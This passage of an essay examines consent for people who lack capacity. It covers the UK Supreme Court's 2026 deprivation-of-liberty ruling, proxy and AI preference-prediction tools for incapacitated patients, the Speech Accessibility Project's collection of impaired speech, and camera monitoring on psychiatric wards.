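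The justices reasoned that valid consent in Article 5 takes its meaning from the European Court of Human Rights, not from national tests of capacity. It concerns what a person understands about their situation and how they experience it. Someone who cannot compare two care plans may still know whether they like where they live, and respecting their dignity means taking that seriously. The justices also rejected the acid test. Courts must still consider supervision and locked doors, but also how normal the home is, why the restrictions exist, whether the person minds them, and whether it is staff or the person's own condition that prevents them from leaving.

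*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) describes how the justices applied this to MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case. She lived in a small NHS children's home, took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. The justices nevertheless thought she had validly consented, because she was happy there, showed no wish to leave, and her medication did not seem to have taken away her ability to form a view.

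The ruling changes what counts as a deprivation of liberty under Article 5. It doesn't lower the test of capacity in the Mental Capacity Act, and someone still has to decide, in her best interests, where a person like MEG should live. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes a passage where the justices distinguish valid consent from waiving a Convention right. Kelly and colleagues explain that a waiver must be free and fully informed, and that the person must have the legal capacity to make it.

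### The charities' case and the first decisions

The charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society opposed the change in court, arguing that liking a home is different from consenting to its restrictions. A woman may be glad to get back from a day out because she likes her routine, or because the last place was worse, and still hate the locked kitchen. Her consent would also be illusory, since the authorities would legally compel her to stay as soon as she objected. Other people can easily misread her, because people with learning disabilities are more likely to agree with whatever someone puts to them, and some autistic people laugh when they are in pain or distress. Once officials decide that she consents, she lives under the same restrictions but loses the independent check on them.

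In extracts in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, the justices accept that some people's wishes will be hard or impossible to establish, but see no reason to ignore everyone else's. They also point out that other laws protect people in care. This is a fair answer to the argument about misreading, at least in a courtroom with time to hear evidence. It is weaker against the argument about restrictions, because MEG's happiness with her home is little evidence of what she thought of being restrained. Independent assessors were also well placed to notice when staff had misread a resident, but staff who believe a resident is content now have less reason to call one in.

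After the ruling, the charities warned in Mind's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* (2026) that the law might treat people as consenting because they don't protest, even if they are sedated. The judgment offers some protection against this, because compliance counts for less if medication could be suppressing objections, and mere compliance may not be enough in any case. But the justices also allowed for tacit consent from someone who understands their situation and doesn't object despite having a realistic chance to. Care workers will often find it hard to tell tacit consent from resignation.

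Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, thinks the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention except by the law of the land. This assumes that the contented resident is detained, which the court denied. Mark Stephens, a lawyer whom Walker interviewed, thinks the ruling may be legally correct but fears that overstretched services will apply it inconsistently. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) tells staff that compliance isn't automatically consent. It suggests that they look at how the person behaves, read the care notes, speak to family and visit more than once if necessary, and says they should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the court.

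In July 2026, in *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, Judge Owens (2026) applied the ruling to a woman of about 25 with a learning disability and little speech. She lived in supported housing with locked outer doors, sensors and window restrictors, and could go out only with staff. She often said she wanted to live with her grandmother, but at other times she named her parents or her advocate, and she used the word "home" for several places. Her grandmother claimed to know which answers were real, but Owens found that the grandmother's wish to have her back had probably influenced this interpretation. Because there was considerable doubt about whether the woman accepted her current home, Owens inferred no consent, found that she was deprived of her liberty and authorised the arrangement for 12 months in her best interests. The rule about serious doubt worked as intended, but applying it took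 a three-day hearing with lawyers on each side.

Stephens's concern about uneven practice looks justified in two other cases. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026; *AGNI* is lawyers' name for the Supreme Court ruling) reports on a young woman who doesn't speak but writes fluently, and objects to her care. Her local authority argued that her safeguards could lapse. The judge disagreed and said she was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) describes an experienced assessor who had been unable to meet a care-home resident but concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The resident had repeatedly objected to living there, and the authority later took a neutral position. Both women already had court proceedings under way. A resident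 without them might have lost her safeguards before any judge heard her objections.

The law may soon change again. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes a case in which a judge found that a closely supervised 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism was not confined. The case is now going straight to the Court of Appeal.

### Whether contentment can permit the use of data

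The Supreme Court did not rule on data collection, so its reasoning applies there only by analogy. The analogy works best for collection that a person can see. A resident who lives behind a locked door meets it every day and can rattle the handle or ask to go home if she hates it, so her calm is some evidence of what she thinks about the door. Similarly, the man with dementia can see the researcher and the microphone, and he can enjoy the session or push the microphone away. His agreement may even count for more than the resident's, because the researcher can leave if he objects, while she may have to stay whatever she says.

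He may still be enjoying the company rather than the recording. To check, the researcher can play back a minute of his voice, show him the recorder and see whether he wants to do more. It is harder to tell whether he accepts a camera on the wall, because he may notice it on the first day and forget it within a week. After that, his calm shows only that he isn't thinking about it. Someone would have to point out the camera from time to time, show him the picture and watch how he reacts.

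He has nothing to react to when a company reuses his recordings. It can copy them, train a model on them or search them for signs of illness, and he would look just as content if it had deleted them all. His behaviour is therefore not evidence of agreement or refusal, and under the court's own rule, such serious doubt about his attitude means that nobody should infer consent. He might show what he thinks years later, if someone plays him a computer talking in his voice and he gets upset, but by then the company will already have trained the model on his recordings.

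Consent also serves a different purpose in the two settings. Under Article 5, a resident's acceptance helps to show that nobody is depriving her of liberty. A company that wants to use someone's recordings needs his permission, which is closer to waiving a right, and the justices kept the stricter requirements for waivers. A person can also lose privacy without feeling the loss, so someone who reads a sleeping man's diary wrongs him even if he never finds out.

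The court's view of the most severely disabled people applies even less well to data collection. The justices held that someone who can't form any idea of leaving isn't deprived of anything when others keep her in a care setting. Whether or not that is right about physical liberty, a woman who can't form any idea of a dataset can still lose her privacy, and a fraudster could use a copy of her voice to deceive her family.

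There is also less need to infer consent from contentment for data use than for living arrangements. A resident has to live somewhere, and treating her as detained may bring intrusive assessments into a home she likes, whereas nobody has to reuse the man's recordings. The court's respect for the views of people without capacity is a good reason to ask him before every session and to stop when he has had enough. But the company needs authority from somewhere else to use the recordings for anything he couldn't see or try for himself, and his smile during the session shouldn't count towards that authority.

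## Decisions by proxies and by models that predict preferences

A man with dementia may enjoy a recording session, but that doesn't mean he has consented to a company reusing his voice. Someone else may be able to consent for him, usually a relative who tries to work out what he would have wanted. Relatives often get this wrong, so some bioethicists want AI models to help relatives predict what the person would have wanted.

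### Who may decide, and by what standard

In the US, state law largely determines who counts as someone's legally authorised representative for research, often by ranking relatives. The protocol for *Characterizing Emergency Department Disposition Conversations for Persons Living With Dementia* requires researchers who find a lower-ranking relative at the bedside to contact the highest-ranking one available. A daughter who visits every day may therefore have less authority than a husband who lives elsewhere.

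*Development of a decision support intervention for family members* explains that in England and Wales, the relative or friend is a consultee, who advises the researchers but doesn't consent for the person. Drug trials follow separate regulations. In the trial described in the *DOMINO-AD protocol*, a personal legal representative consented for patients with Alzheimer's disease who couldn't, and researchers enrolled nobody who refused or became very distressed. Italy's rules were stricter when Porteri and Petrini (2015) examined them in *Research involving subjects with Alzheimer's disease in Italy*. Only a court-appointed representative could consent, so a wife or son couldn't do so without being appointed.

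Proxies use two main standards. Under substituted judgment, they try to decide as the person would have decided. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what would be best for the person. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order for medical decisions. A proxy should first follow any wishes the patient expressed. If there are none, the proxy should use the patient's values and past choices to infer what they would have wanted. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows anything about their values, the proxy should use the best-interests standard.

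The answer can depend on which standard the proxy uses. Suppose the man gave blood for forty years and signed up for every study his doctor mentioned. Substituted judgment points towards letting researchers use his recordings. But he will gain nothing and lose some privacy, so his best interests point the other way. Johansson and Broström (2016), in *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, argue that research that doesn't benefit the participant is generally against their best interests, because even a blood test or a short survey is a small burden.

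*Toward Revising the Ethical Boundaries of Research With Noncompetent Subjects* discusses a case in which the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence that a woman would have wanted her life-sustaining treatment stopped. If the same standard applied to research, a proxy could consent only with strong evidence that the person would have agreed.

### How well relatives predict

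*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies with a total of 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their proxies separately predicted the answers. In one situation, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. Proxies predicted 68% of the answers correctly. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

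Some later papers understate how accurate proxies are. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, for example, states that they are no more reliable than chance, but 68% is better than the 50% that random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Doing better than random guessing is still a weak standard. If 70% of patients refuse a treatment, someone who has never met any of them can be right 70% of the time by always predicting a refusal.

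Proxies may make some of their errors because they aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Research Advance Directives*, a paper on Alzheimer's research, cites another study in which the judgments of 62.5% of proxies reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. Patients also change their minds, and according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% do so unpredictably, so no one could predict every patient's preferences correctly.

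Structured conversation may help more than the review suggests. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial with 171 pairs in which a trained nurse led discussions between some patients and their proxies about what the patient would want in different medical situations. Those proxies predicted 84.5% of the patients' answers correctly, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two groups. Some of this gain may come from proxies remembering a recent conversation. Ordinary planning seems to help much less, since *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which taking part in advance care planning didn't predict how well people knew their partner's preferences.

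Proxies are no better at predicting patients' choices about research. *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research* surveyed 208 patients and their representatives and found poor agreement between them, although nearly three quarters of the patients would have liked to take part in a study. It also cites a smaller US survey in which the gap between patients and proxies was under 5% for a study that only collected clinical and demographic data, but grew with the complexity of the study. This is mildly encouraging for data collection, but the use of hospital records in research is much more familiar than a computer learning from someone's voice, and no survey here asked proxies about the latter.

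### Why a wrong yes is usually worse

A proxy can let a company use a man's recordings when he would have refused, or keep them out when he would have agreed. Johansson and Broström think that mistakenly including him is usually worse than mistakenly excluding him when the research doesn't benefit him. Including him exposes him to burdens and risks, may use him merely as a means to other people's ends, and may violate his right not to be experimented on without consent. If he is mistakenly excluded, nobody has used him, and he has no general right to take part in research.

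Let *p* be the probability that the person would have agreed, *a* the harm of a wrong yes and *b* the harm of a wrong no. Saying yes has the lower expected harm only if *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, if *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the proxy needs to be more than 50% sure. If a wrong yes is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and a proxy whose yes is right only 68% of the time should refuse. Johansson and Broström don't set a number, and they accept that someone who cares a great deal about following the person's wishes could reasonably choose a lower threshold.

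They also admit that if every proxy reasoned this way, a lot of valuable research would stop. They think society should deal with that problem, because a proxy represents one person and shouldn't weigh his interests against everybody else's. This seems right about the proxy's role, but it can understate *b*. A man who spent his life volunteering loses something if his family keeps him out of a project that would help people who talk like him. His relatives can count that loss when they weigh his interests and still represent only him.

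### Wishes written down in advance

Someone who expects to lose capacity can write an advance research directive while they still have it, recording which studies they would join later. *Advance research directives* argues that this extends people's control over their lives, since many patients want to help those who get the same disease after them. The review *Advance directives in dementia* (2010) concluded that people generally regard treatment directives as valid, but that these directives seem to have only a marginal effect. Research directives also have to cover studies that nobody has designed yet. MDedge reports that the psychiatrist Scott Kim recommends using them as guidance and leaving some flexibility.

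Philosophers disagree about whether such instructions should bind someone whose interests have changed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who seemed remarkably happy with her music, painting and peanut butter sandwiches. He imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and he thought her doctors should follow it and let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that Margo can no longer form a view of her whole life, so her earlier view still stands, and ignoring it would violate her autonomy.

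Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the Margo who exists now has a life worth protecting. The woman who signed the document had never had dementia and may have badly misjudged what it would be like. She also can no longer reconsider, as a patient with capacity could on the day of an operation. And Dresser doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since some take each day as it comes.

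Both positions have awkward results. Dworkin's would let a woman's fear of dementia, formed while she was healthy, end her life when she has dementia and is content. Dresser's would let carers set aside almost any earlier wish once the person had forgotten it, including a lifelong vegetarian's wish not to eat meat. In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska suggested a middle way, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things, rather than merely enjoy them, long after they have lost sight of their life as a whole. If so, Margo's current values might deserve respect as her own.

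How the dispute applies to voice data differs with whether the recording already exists, because Dresser's argument depends on what the person now feels and enjoys. If a woman agreed to recordings at 60 but is frightened of the microphone at 75, her fear is a good reason to stop, whatever she signed. Using an existing file doesn't affect her daily experience, so few present interests compete with her earlier wishes. Those wishes should therefore have more authority over the use of old recordings than over whether to make new ones. They would still need to be specific, since a sentence about "helping research" hardly covers a company that wants to sell synthetic voices.

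### Choosing who will decide

A person who can't decide about a study may still be able to say whom they trust to decide for them. For *Preservation of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker* (2011), Kim, Karlawish and colleagues interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's about two imaginary trials, one testing a new drug and a riskier one testing cells implanted in the brain. Five experienced psychiatrists watched videos of the interviews and judged what each person was capable of deciding.

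| | Drug trial | Brain-implant trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to consent to the trial | 106 | 157 |
| Of these, able to appoint a research proxy | 40 (37.7%) | 86 (54.8%) |

The proportion is higher for the implant trial because more people with milder difficulties failed the harder test. Only seven of 186 people convinced all five psychiatrists that they could consent to the trial.

These judgements are opinions about imaginary trials, and experts often disagree about capacity. Even so, a woman who can't follow a consent form may still have a view about who should sign it. A company can easily ask her, "Who should decide this for you?" Most of the people who couldn't consent to the drug trial couldn't appoint a proxy either, so it is better to ask early. The review of proxies' accuracy found no sign that chosen proxies predict better, but she may have other reasons for her choice, such as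 wanting someone who will be kind or will stand up to the researchers.

### Predicting from what similar people want

Preference predictors are meant to improve on relatives' guesses. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a detailed proposal for one in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model that relates these characteristics to the answers. Doctors would enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get a probability, such as a 70% chance that she would refuse intensive care.

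Funer and Hempeler describe three ways to use a model's prediction of a patient's preferences. It could inform the discussion, it could be the default unless the proxy objects, or it could be a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could overturn. Others have suggested letting an algorithm decide when the patient has no legally authorised proxy.

Many people support using models that predict patients' preferences. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% were opposed. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people who had experience as proxies were in favour. However, people who support a tool that informs their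 family may not want it to make the decision.

Critics object that using the model would mean treating a patient according to what similar people tend to want. Even if its prediction were right, the reasons for it would have nothing to do with her as an individual. An 80-year-old Catholic widow may disagree with most others like her, and she would most want somebody to know her views when they differ from theirs.

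### A model trained on one person's writing

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024 to meet this objection. Developers would start with a general language model, which predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. They would then train it further on the patient's emails, posts, health records or answers to interview questions, so that its text becomes more like hers. A doctor could then ask the model whether she would want life support.

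The main argument for building a model that predicts patients' preferences is that the alternatives work badly. Most people never write a directive, and proxies are wrong about a third of the time and often find the task very distressing. A model could cover the last few weeks, when the family may not have spoken to the patient, and it could help people who have no family. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend such models in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but stress that a model would be one source of evidence among several and that people would remain responsible for the decision.

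Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails regardless of what the patient has written. She imagines Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash. If Alice recently wrote to a friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked up to a machine, the family should read that message rather than a model's paraphrase, which would leave out when she said it, to whom and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, but from patterns in other people's writing. It is then in effect a population model, although its answer may sound like her.

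Real evidence is more likely to be mixed, which causes a further problem. Alice might have repeated her church's view on life support for years but recently admitted to a friend that she no longer believed it. A model trained on all her messages is likely to reproduce the view that appears most often. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds relevant statements on both sides and quotes them with their dates and sources, so that the family and doctors can weigh them. She accepts that this exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the patient's friends than a one-line prediction would.

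Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before her paper, so it doesn't answer her directly, but some of it is relevant. They regard the model's tendency to fall back on other people's views as a technical problem that different training could reduce. They also imagine a model that gives its reasons, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. This is very close to Marchegiani's search tool, and it would help only if someone could check that the email exists.

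Her dilemma is less strict than it seems, because evidence of a person's wishes can be partial. A woman may never have mentioned voice recordings but have left hundreds of small clues, such as refusing store loyalty cards, covering her webcam and cheerfully joining a DNA project. No single clue settles the question, and a model might combine them better than a tired son could. But the family couldn't tell whether the model's conclusion came from the woman's clues or from other people's. For now, using AI to show the family the clues seems safer than using it to draw the conclusion.

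### Testing the predictions

There is still little evidence on how accurate these models are. Earp and colleagues report that a machine-learning prototype by Starke and colleagues (2025), which uses different methods from their own proposal, had a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. This is slightly above the 68% for proxies in the 2006 review. But the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that the prototype would predict a particular patient's preferences more accurately than the patient's daughter would.

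Another study supports the personalised predictor less than its reported accuracy suggests. Researchers gave a language model long interviews with 1,052 people and asked it to predict their answers to a social survey. Marchegiani reports that it got 84% of preferences right, and Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most proxies achieve. But Earp and colleagues also explain that the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a model that reached 85% of that would get 68% of the answers right. Marchegiani also points out that this model was given each person's interview when making its predictions, whereas the personalised predictor would have to rely on what it had learned in training.

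In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Quek and colleagues tested an agent that people could train as their own proxy for decisions about resuscitation. The 15 participants were aged 41 to 68, mostly well educated, and able to make their own decisions. Each told the agent what mattered to them in daily life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their comments went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

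Participants accepted the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%) after reading the argument for it. In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's own first choice in only 56 cases (74.7%). Always picking the group's more popular answer in each scenario, with no knowledge of the individuals, would have matched 53, although that answer was known only after the participants had chosen.

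The nine reversals might show that the agent helped people think, or that a fluent list of reasons is persuasive, which would be worrying in a proxy. These participants could argue back. A person with advanced dementia couldn't, and someone with an intellectual disability who tends to agree with confident people might accept nearly everything the agent recommended. That would raise the agreement rate but make it even weaker evidence that the recommendations matched the person's own preferences.

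Several participants seem to have noticed the agent's limits. One said it "just followed what I want". Some imagined using it to explore their values or rehearse hard choices, while others imagined it defending their wishes in a family argument or making decisions with a human's approval.

### People who never had capacity or left few records

Substituted judgment relies on views the person held when they had capacity. A woman who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth has never had a view about data, so there is no earlier view for a model to recover. Imagining what she would choose if she had capacity reveals very little about her, because a woman with capacity would have had a different education, different friends and probably different worries.

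Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss a similar problem with children. A model might predict what a 12-year-old who refuses a heart transplant will think at 18, but that prediction can't support substituted judgment in the adult sense, because she has no earlier competent preferences to respect. They think it might still help adults judge her best interests. The prediction could also be self-fulfilling, since the treatment she gets will influence what she later values. If someone will never gain capacity, there is no future competent decision to predict.

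A more modest prediction could be useful. A model might detect, or a care worker might remember, that a woman becomes tense whenever strangers film her and relaxes when her sister holds the camera. This is evidence of what she likes, and it should inform judgements about her best interests and how people treat her during a session. It has no bearing on whether she would license her recordings, a question she has never faced.

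Other people have plenty of views but few written records of them. Someone who types two words a minute on a communication device won't have years of emails to train a model on. The researcher who tested AI suggestions on his own device had nearly 20,000 messages for training, but he was a fast and prolific typist. For many people with impairments, someone else wrote most of the text about them. A model trained on care notes would learn what staff thought of a resident, in the staff's words. If her file contained messages from facilitated communication, the model would learn to imitate her facilitator.

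A population model wouldn't fill the gap very well because it depends on surveys, which often leave out people with intellectual disability or aphasia. It would therefore estimate their preferences from the answers of people who completed long questionnaires without difficulty.

A personalised predictor is also poorly suited to data consent, because somebody would have to give a model a man's private messages to find out whether he would let a company have ten minutes of his voice. Earp and colleagues would ask people for permission to use their data while they still have capacity, and they suggest running the model on a local computer. If nobody asked in time, they would accept a proxy's permission or use only what the man had made public. Using his private messages may be worth it when his life is at stake, but hardly for a speech dataset that doesn't need his recording.

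### Whether a predicted yes is consent

Even if all these problems were solved and a model could predict people's choices perfectly, its prediction that the man would have agreed would not give the company his consent. In the earlier example of the mug, the owner is out of the room and would gladly have lent it. A colleague who knows this has a good excuse for taking it, but she still doesn't have his permission.

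Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to explain how an advance directive differs from a prediction of someone's preferences. An advance directive is evidence of what a person wants, but it is also an act, like making a promise or signing a will, in which the person uses their authority to settle the matter. A prediction can only describe the person, so if a model predicted that a woman would leave her house to her nephew, no court would treat the output as her will, however accurate the model was.

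Marchegiani thinks that old messages can sometimes contain such an act, for instance when a patient discusses organ donation with a friend and decides to become a donor. That seems plausible for a clear decision about a known question. But she doesn't decide anything about her recordings by remarking that she finds talking computers fun.

Earp and colleagues say their model shouldn't always predict what the person would actually choose. If a patient would refuse an injection only because he is terrified of needles, they want the model to recommend what fits his deeper values. This is a reasonable way to care for an unconscious patient. But a woman who values science might still refuse to be recorded because she is embarrassed by her speech. Everyone would have to accept that refusal if she made it herself, whereas a model that discounted her embarrassment would recommend recording her.

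If a reliable model predicts that a person would have objected to a company using their recordings, the company has a good reason to stop, because it doesn't need permission to leave the recordings alone. A prediction that the person would have agreed is only evidence to show a proxy, who has the authority to decide and can be held accountable for the decision. The same distinction matters for AI agents that accept terms on a user's behalf.

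Prediction is most promising when it is used before a person loses capacity. Earp and colleagues mention other researchers' suggestion that a model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. A woman with early dementia might read "You would let researchers use your voice, but not companies", cross out the second half and sign. The draft would have to avoid steering her, as the care-planning agent may have steered some of its users. A supporter could go through it with her, but the decision would be her own, and she could change it later.

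## Collecting and reusing personal data for AI

How much say a woman gets over the use of her data depends on who wants it and where it comes from. A company that wants to record her voice usually has to ask her first, but a hospital that already holds her medical records, or has a camera on her bedroom wall, can often use the records or footage without asking.

### The Speech Accessibility Project

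The Speech Accessibility Project records impaired speech so that companies can build better speech recognisers. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to its *FAQ on using our data*, the project began in April 2023 with people who have Parkinson's disease. From November 2023 to December 2025 it recruited adults with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (the most common motor neurone disease) and people who had had a stroke. Some earlier projects turned away people from these groups. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) describes an Italian dataset of dysarthric speech that excluded anyone with aphasia, dementia or intellectual disability.

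People who join the Speech Accessibility Project sign up online and then meet a mentor. For participants with Parkinson's, the mentors were speech-language pathologists, according to *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Before approving a participant, the mentor listened to their speech, checked that they could manage the recording, and made sure they understood the consent form. Participants then recorded about 400 commands, sentences and short answers at home, with a relative's help if they needed it. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, participants are paid up to $180 in Amazon gift codes, in three parts that depend on the number of recordings, and a caregiver who helps can get up to $90 on the same schedule.

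The consent form covered both commercial and noncommercial use. Google's Project Euphonia had already collected a lot of impaired speech, but it couldn't share the recordings because the speakers' original consent didn't allow it. Other datasets were open to researchers but not for commercial use, so companies couldn't use them to improve the products disabled people buy. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues also recognised that many people won't contribute to a dataset that anyone can copy and use for anything.

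The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings with organisations that sign a data-use agreement and submit a one-page proposal. These organisations may use the recordings in commercial products, but they may not pass them on or try to identify speakers, and they must promptly delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws (Speech Accessibility Project, 2024). The project withholds each speaker's age, gender and ethnicity and publishes only overall figures. The project's *Conduct research through the project* lists about 65 organisations as users of the data. The current data package has 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people.

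These are real limits, but each organisation holds its own copy of the recordings, and the university can't easily see what happens to it. An old neighbour could also still recognise a speaker's voice after the name is removed. None of the consent terms that Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues list rules out using the recordings to make a computer talk like the speaker. One more sentence on the form could have settled whether this is allowed, but it seems to depend on which proposals the university accepts.

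The Speech Accessibility Project's recordings help speech recognisers make fewer mistakes. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues found that a recogniser trained on audiobook readers got 36.3% of words wrong when people with Parkinson's read or said something new to it, while one trained on the project's recordings got 23.7% wrong. The project reports that Microsoft gained 18% to 60% in accuracy by using the data. Some groups may have benefited much less than others. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) reports that about 74% of the recordings in the November 2024 package came from people with Parkinson's, 4% from people with Down syndrome and 2% from people who had had a stroke. The project was aiming for 400 people from each group, so later packages may be more balanced.

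The Speech Accessibility Project doesn't accept people from Illinois, Texas or Washington. Its sign-up page cites state privacy laws without naming them, but all three states regulate biometric data, which can include voiceprints (patterns that identify a speaker). Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint, bans companies from profiting from it and lets people sue. A recording isn't itself a voiceprint, but software can make one from it, so lawyers have reason to be cautious. Illinois protects a woman with cerebral palsy from careless companies, but she can't contribute recordings to a project with ethics approval, even if she lives across the road from the university that runs it. An exception for approved research with enforceable limits on use would probably serve her better.

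### Who agreed for people with Down syndrome

Many of the people the Speech Accessibility Project wanted to recruit had never heard of it or didn't trust it, and some had had bad experiences with research. The project therefore worked with nearly 15 organisations that already served them, and through these it reached 4,500 people and enrolled nearly 2,000. One organisation, Pathfinder Village, a community for people with Down syndrome and other developmental disabilities, helped recruit adults across New York State (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025).

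The Speech Accessibility Project also made recording easier. It gave people with Down syndrome shorter sentences and more familiar topics, such as how to send a text message instead of how to change a tyre. Anyone who couldn't read the screen could repeat each sentence after a synthetic voice. In its announcement for people with Down syndrome, the project said graduate students would guide participants and their caregivers through signing up.

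The project has published much less about how these participants consented. Neither that announcement nor the general FAQ explains who signs if an adult has a guardian, or what a mentor does if someone still doesn't understand the form. The paper by Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues doesn't either, though it mainly covers the Parkinson's phase. An earlier Speech Accessibility Project sign-up form asked which condition applied to "you or your loved one", so relatives could evidently start the process. US federal rules don't require an adult's own assent when a representative consents, so a mother could lawfully sign up an adult daughter who lacks capacity and doesn't want to take part, unless the ethics board or the mentor required the daughter's assent.

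Many adults with Down syndrome could probably understand this request if someone explained it well, whether or not they have a guardian. The mentor should have the same conversation with all of them and treat a guardian's signature as an addition to the person's own answer. The project could help other developers by publishing the questions its mentors asked, how many people needed a second explanation, and how often someone else signed.

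People who had had a stroke received more support with consent. The Speech Accessibility Project (2024) describes mentors from Lingraphica, a maker of communication devices, who helped people understand the study and consent to it. The National Aphasia Association's *Speech Accessibility Project*, a short notice with an aphasia-friendly description, invites people who can answer yes-or-no questions, follow basic instructions and read or repeat simple sentences. These requirements suit a project that needs to know what each speaker was trying to say, but they exclude people with severe aphasia.

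Partner organisations and caregivers can also make it harder to refuse. Some partners' employees worked as mentors, and a participant may not want to disappoint someone who helps her every week. The older people who heard about a study from their meal-delivery charity may have felt the same way. A caregiver gets $30 each time the participant reaches another 200 recordings, so the person best placed to notice that the participant has had enough earns less if she stops. Caregivers deserve pay for their time, but the project could pay them by the hour, including for the consent conversation, whether the participant says yes or no.

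### Cameras in psychiatric wards and care homes

Someone who turns down the Speech Accessibility Project loses only the payment, but a patient with a camera in her hospital bedroom has far less choice. The best-known of these camera systems in England is Oxevision, which its maker renamed LIO in 2025. It uses an infrared sensor and a camera to monitor movement, pulse and breathing from a distance. CQC's *Brief guide*, written for inspectors by the regulator of English health and care services, dates widespread use of such systems to 2018 or earlier. Half of England's mental health trusts have used Oxevision, according to figures in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust (2025) included a mental health ward for older people in a pilot that began in early 2024, and some patients on such wards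 are likely to have dementia.

The cameras let staff check that someone is breathing without waking them, and the maker says they have helped staff respond to safety incidents. Some patients find them unbearable. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* describes people who slept in a bathroom or corridor instead of their bedrooms. It also quotes campaigners who say hospitals don't always ask for consent and the cameras can retraumatise people who fear surveillance or abuse. Stop Oxevision, a campaign group of people with experience of these wards, objects in its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* to cameras that cover every bedroom around the clock without continuing consent or an assessment of each patient's risk.

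Whether the cameras make patients safer is also disputed. Campaigners have told the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths in mental health care in Essex, that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking in person and that some patients died as a result. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) links to a paper that found no statistically significant association between the cameras and four of five measures of patient safety. This finding doesn't prove the cameras have no effect, but it gives little support for putting one in every room.

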